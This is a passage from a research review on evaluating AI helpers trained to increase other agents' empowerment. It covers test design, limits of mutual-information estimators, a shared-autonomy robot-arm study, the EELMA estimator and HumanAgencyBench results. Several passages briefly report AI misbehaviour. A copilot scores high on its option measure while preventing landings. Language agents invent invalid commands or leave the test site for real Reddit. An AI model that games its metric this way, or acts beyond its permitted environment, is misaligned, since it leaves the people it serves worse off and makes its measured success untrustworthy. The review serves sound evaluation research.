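| Box in the hallway, helper can pull it back | Little or none | Little | Strongly, if the goal is beyond it | Strongly, if the bystander is near it |
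| Box in the hallway, helper cannot pull it back | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly, if the goal is beyond it | Strongly, if the bystander is near it |
| Helper stands on the bystander's goal | Little or none | None while it stays still | Strongly | Hardly |
| Three-step freeze | Little or none | Little | Only if it counts rewards along the way | Strongly |

Krakovna and colleagues point out another limitation of empowerment. If an agent destroys a vase and replaces it with something equally useful, its empowerment may stay the same. Similarly, a helper could close the bystander's route to the pharmacy and open one to an equally large storeroom without changing the bystander's empowerment.

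## How should such a helper be tested?

A convincing test would check whether recipients reach goals that the helper doesn't know about. It would use recipients that can learn, include situations where nobody wants help, and compare the helper with strong alternatives. No study has yet done all of this.

### What counts as success

Researchers have judged helpers by the recipient's task reward, by the option measure, and by what people say about the help. These measures can give conflicting results. Du and colleagues' hovering copilot kept the lander manoeuvrable but stopped the pilot from landing, so the option measure was high and the task reward was low. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

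When the option measure is also the helper's reward, it is the weakest evidence that the recipient is better off, because a high score shows only that the training worked. Success at hidden goals is a better main outcome, but an average over goals can hide a serious failure. Suppose a recipient has ten possible goals and reaches each half the time without help. A helper that raises nine of these success rates to 60% and cuts the tenth to zero raises the average to 54%. Reporting the success rate for the worst goal alongside the average would reveal the problem. Studies with people also need to ask participants about the help, and researchers should decide in advance which outcome matters most.

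### Who plays the recipient

The recipient is usually a program with fixed behaviour. The table lists the main studies.

| Study | Recipient | Environment | What the helper's reward or training uses | Compared with | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Simulated, then people | Grid with blocks, Lunar Lander | Empowerment, variance shortcut | Goal inference in the grid, copilot without the bonus in the game | 20 |
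| Van der Heiden and colleagues (navigation) | Simulated, then people steering simulated walkers | Shared walking space | Empowerment | Navigation without the empowerment term | 30 |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Trained programs, mostly frozen | Grids, foraging, tag, resource sharing | Reachable-state count, state entropy, policy entropy | Random and supervised helpers, AvE | 0 |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Simulated person, network imitating human players | Grid with blocks, Overcooked | Effective empowerment | Goal and reward inference, AvE, random helper | 0 |
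| Heitzig and Potham | Simulated person | Grid with a key | Goal-counting power | Nothing | 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Scripted route planners | Grids with a bystander | Empowerment | Goal inference, random helper | 0 |
| Ellis and colleagues | Language models, then people | Programming | Predictability of text | Untrained and simpler assistants | 18 |

These seven studies tested 68 people in total, and all but 18 of them were playing or steering something in a simulation.

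A recipient whose behavior is fixed can make a helper look better or worse than it is. Suppose a recipient's usual route takes 10 steps. A door four steps away opens onto a shortcut that takes 6 steps in total. If the door is shut, the recipient must walk back and take the usual route, which brings the total to 18. If the helper opens the door half the time, a recipient that always tries the door averages 12 steps and does worse than it would alone. A recipient that learns would give up on the door and take 10. If the helper opens the door 80% of the time, trying it takes 8.4 steps on average, but a recipient that always takes its usual route never benefits.

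Yang and colleagues kept their recipients' behaviour fixed to isolate the effect of the helper's training, and they name adaptive bystanders as a next step. A better test would include recipients that keep learning and recipients unlike those the helper trained with. It would also remove the helper at the end to show whether the recipient has become worse at acting alone.

### Situations where nobody needs help

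Most test environments guarantee that the recipient needs help. Du and colleagues' simulated person starts behind blocks, and Yang and colleagues' layout generator discards any grid where it cannot trap the recipient. Such tests measure the benefit of helping but not the harm of interfering.

Suppose a helper saves 10 steps per episode when the recipient is stuck and adds 2 steps by getting in the way when it isn't. In a test where the recipient is always stuck, the helper saves 10 steps per episode. If recipients in ordinary use are stuck in only 10% of episodes, the helper adds 0.8 steps per episode on average. It saves steps overall only if recipients are stuck in more than one episode in six.

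Franzmeyer and colleagues' narrow passage is a useful exception because the helper could do best there by staying away. Every test suite should include cases like this, and cases where the recipient wants a door left shut. Researchers could then report how often the helper interferes when it should do nothing.

### Baselines that are too weak

In Overcooked, a random helper usually beat AvE and reward inference, so ESR's lead over those two methods is weak evidence of how well it helps. Comparisons with an idle helper and with one trained on the recipient's own reward would be more informative. In Cramped Room, ESR scored 91 and the random helper 69. ESR would have closed about 70% of the gap between the random helper and one trained on the game's score if the trained helper reached 100, but only 17% if it reached 200. Du and colleagues included a helper that knew the goal in their grid experiments,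 so those results are easier to judge.

The number of training runs matters too. ESR's result in Cramped Room averages 15 runs, but its result in Coordination Ring averages only five.

### Compared with what?

Whether a helper empowers someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a hospital corridor has eight rooms, and a trained robot blocks four of the doors with equipment while helping a nurse. A patient can then enter the other four rooms, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. A robot that moved equipment at random would have left only two doors clear. An idle robot would have blocked the way to four rooms from where it was parked. With no robot, all eight doors would have been clear.

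| Reference | Patient's empowerment under the reference | Effect of the trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random robot | 1 bit | Empowers the patient by 1 bit |
| Idle robot | 2 bits | No change |
| No robot | 3 bits | Disempowers the patient by 1 bit |

A hospital deciding whether to buy the robot should compare it with having no robot. An engineer who wants to separate the effect of the robot's actions from the effect of its taking up space should compare it with an idle one. The random robot is a poor baseline for either purpose because nobody would deploy it.

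Yang and colleagues' random reference helper also affects what counts as harm. In one of their layouts, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and the trained helper doesn't move the box. A random helper that can move any box will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so the trained helper counts as disempowering the bystander. Compared with an idle helper, it would count as having no effect. Reporting all three comparisons would distinguish harm a helper causes from help it fails to give.

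### What the estimate can detect

An estimate of empowerment may also leave out the behaviour under test. Yang and colleagues define a bystander's empowerment using the trained helper's policy, but their estimator makes every other agent, including the helper, move at random. The estimate therefore reflects where the helper has put itself and the boxes, but not what it will do next. Two helpers in the same starting position get the same score even if one steps into a doorway whenever the bystander approaches and the other steps aside. Simulating the trained helper's policy would fix this.

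Contrastive estimates have a different limit, log N, where N is the number of candidates from which the network picks the real future. The estimate of mutual information is log N minus the network's loss, which cannot be negative. With 256 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed 8 bits.

The estimate can be too low even when the true value is well below that limit. Suppose an agent chooses at random among four actions, each leading to its own room, so the true value is 2 bits. Even a perfect network can't distinguish the real future from a decoy that shows the same room, so its estimate averages only 1.32 bits with four candidates and 1.97 with 64. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* gives maximum values of 1.19 and 1.93 for these cases. The averages here exceed both, so the paper's bound is too low, but its warning that the estimate falls short is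 correct.

The limit does not directly cap ESR's reward, because ESR uses the difference between two learned scores rather than the loss, and these scores have no maximum. The quantity ESR estimates is also small, because one action cannot carry more information than its entropy, which is at most 2.58 bits for the six actions in Overcooked. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) makes a similar point about a physics problem, where the true value is only a few bits and the limit doesn't matter.

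The number of candidates can still affect how well the network learns. Suppose the current situation narrows the future down to one possibility in 1,024, and the person's action narrows it further to one in 2,048, adding 1 bit of information. With 256 candidates, the situation alone is usually enough to identify the real future, so knowing the action improves the loss by only about 0.12 bits. Training then gives a weak signal about the person's influence, which the helper's reward is meant to measure. More candidates would help, as would decoys from very similar situations.

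The limit matters more for a test that uses the loss to measure a person's influence over a long sequence of actions. In a simple case like the one above, a rise from 10 to 12 bits would appear as a rise from 7.76 to 7.94. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* warns that the true value for natural images is likely to exceed the limit.

Other estimators don't fully solve the problem. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) found that existing lower bounds are either too low or very noisy when the true value is large. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proved that a lower bound which holds with high confidence for any distribution can grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Guaranteeing twice as many bits therefore takes roughly the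 square of the number of samples. An estimate can exceed this limit, but without the guarantee. The best check is to try an estimator in small worlds where researchers can calculate the exact answer.

### Measured control and felt control

People can feel less in control even when a helper knows exactly what they want. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm to a can with a joystick. The system set the arm's direction by mixing two commands:

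output = α · robot's command + (1 − α) · person's command

The robot's command always pointed straight at the can, and the joystick set the speed. Each person tried five values of α, from 0 (no assistance) to 1 (the robot chooses the direction). After each attempt, they rated four statements about their control, such as whether the arm had moved as they intended. All four ratings fell as α rose.

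The arm also took shorter paths with more assistance. Across 120 attempts, path length had a correlation of 0.52 with people's sense of control. α affected both, so this doesn't show that inefficient paths make people feel in control. In some attempts with a high α, the path was nearly optimal and the person still rated their sense of control above neutral, so an efficient path doesn't rule out feeling in control.

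Empowerment can stay high despite this loss of felt control. Suppose the person can push the joystick in four directions while the robot steers forward. With α at 0.25, the four commands still produce four different movements, so one-step empowerment stays at 2 bits, although a push to the left sends the arm 18° off course. With α at 0.75, a push to the left sends it 72° off course, and a push backward moves it forward. Empowerment is still 1.58 bits, because the person can produce three different movements.

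Collier and colleagues suggest using this angle between the person's command and the arm's movement to monitor one part of the sense of agency. The angle was larger when people felt less in control. It would also distinguish a helper that overrides people's commands from one that only moves obstacles out of their way, since moving obstacles leaves the angle at zero. The study tested only help that overrides commands, so it doesn't show how people would feel about a helper rewarded for their options.

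In a second part of the study, people could set α with a dial. Over 192 attempts, the average setting was around 0.5 in 54% of attempts, around 1 in 20%, and 0 in 5%. The dial started at 0.5, and people did not move it in two thirds of the attempts, so many may have accepted the default. Starting the dial at a random position would give better evidence of how much help people want. Most participants were young adults from a university's research pool, and Collier and colleagues caution that people with disabilities may experience control differently.

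### Measuring an AI agent's influence from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* presents EELMA, which estimates effective empowerment from written records of what an agent saw and did. A language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers. Like ESR, EELMA then trains two scores, one that uses the action and one that doesn't. Its estimate is the average difference between them.

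The researchers first tested EELMA on text versions of a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the exact values. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and those values was between 0.80 and 0.94. When different sentences described the same grid position, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for estimates made by counting sentences.

The results were more mixed in realistic tasks. Four language models worked on four simulated websites. On three of the sites, models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, but on a shopping site there was no clear relationship. The correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39 across all 16 combinations of model and site, and 0.71 across six combinations in a customer-service test. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few data points.

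EELMA's failures are useful warnings for anyone who wants to use it to test helpers:

- **Errors can look like control.** In the retail part of the customer-service test, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages.
- **Irrelevant control counts.** On a copy of Reddit, one model left the test site in 43 of 106 attempts, often for the real Reddit, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it do the task.
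- **Estimates can be impossible.** Typing a valid username or password scored 0.27 bits on average and typing an invalid one scored −0.09, although true mutual information is never negative.

Researchers could test a helper by treating the user's messages, rather than the agent's commands, as the actions and estimating how much those messages affect what happens later. The first failure would remain, because an assistant that gave a different error message for each request could make the user seem powerful.

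### Scoring an assistant's replies

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 language models on six behaviours expected to support people's agency. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages, and automatic filtering kept 500 good and varied ones. A second model, o3, marked the tested models' replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting some for each fault.

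| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life choice to the user | 39.2% |
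| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to act as a partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Newer models were not always better. Four of the newest scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% and the later Claude 4 Sonnet only 12.7%. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. The newest models in the study include GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so the scores don't cover the models that have since replaced them.

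To check the automatic marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while one person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The marking is therefore fairly consistent with human opinion, but people disagree a lot about what supports agency.

Some of the tested behaviours are also debatable goals for a helper. Ellis and colleagues designed their coding assistant to avoid interrupting people with questions, which would lower its score on this test. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer, and they advise against trying to maximise the scores.

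The benchmark scores single replies to simulated users, so it cannot show whether anyone ends up with more control over their life. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for example in education. Researchers could give some students an assistant that guides them and other students an assistant that supplies answers, then test what both groups can do without an assistant.
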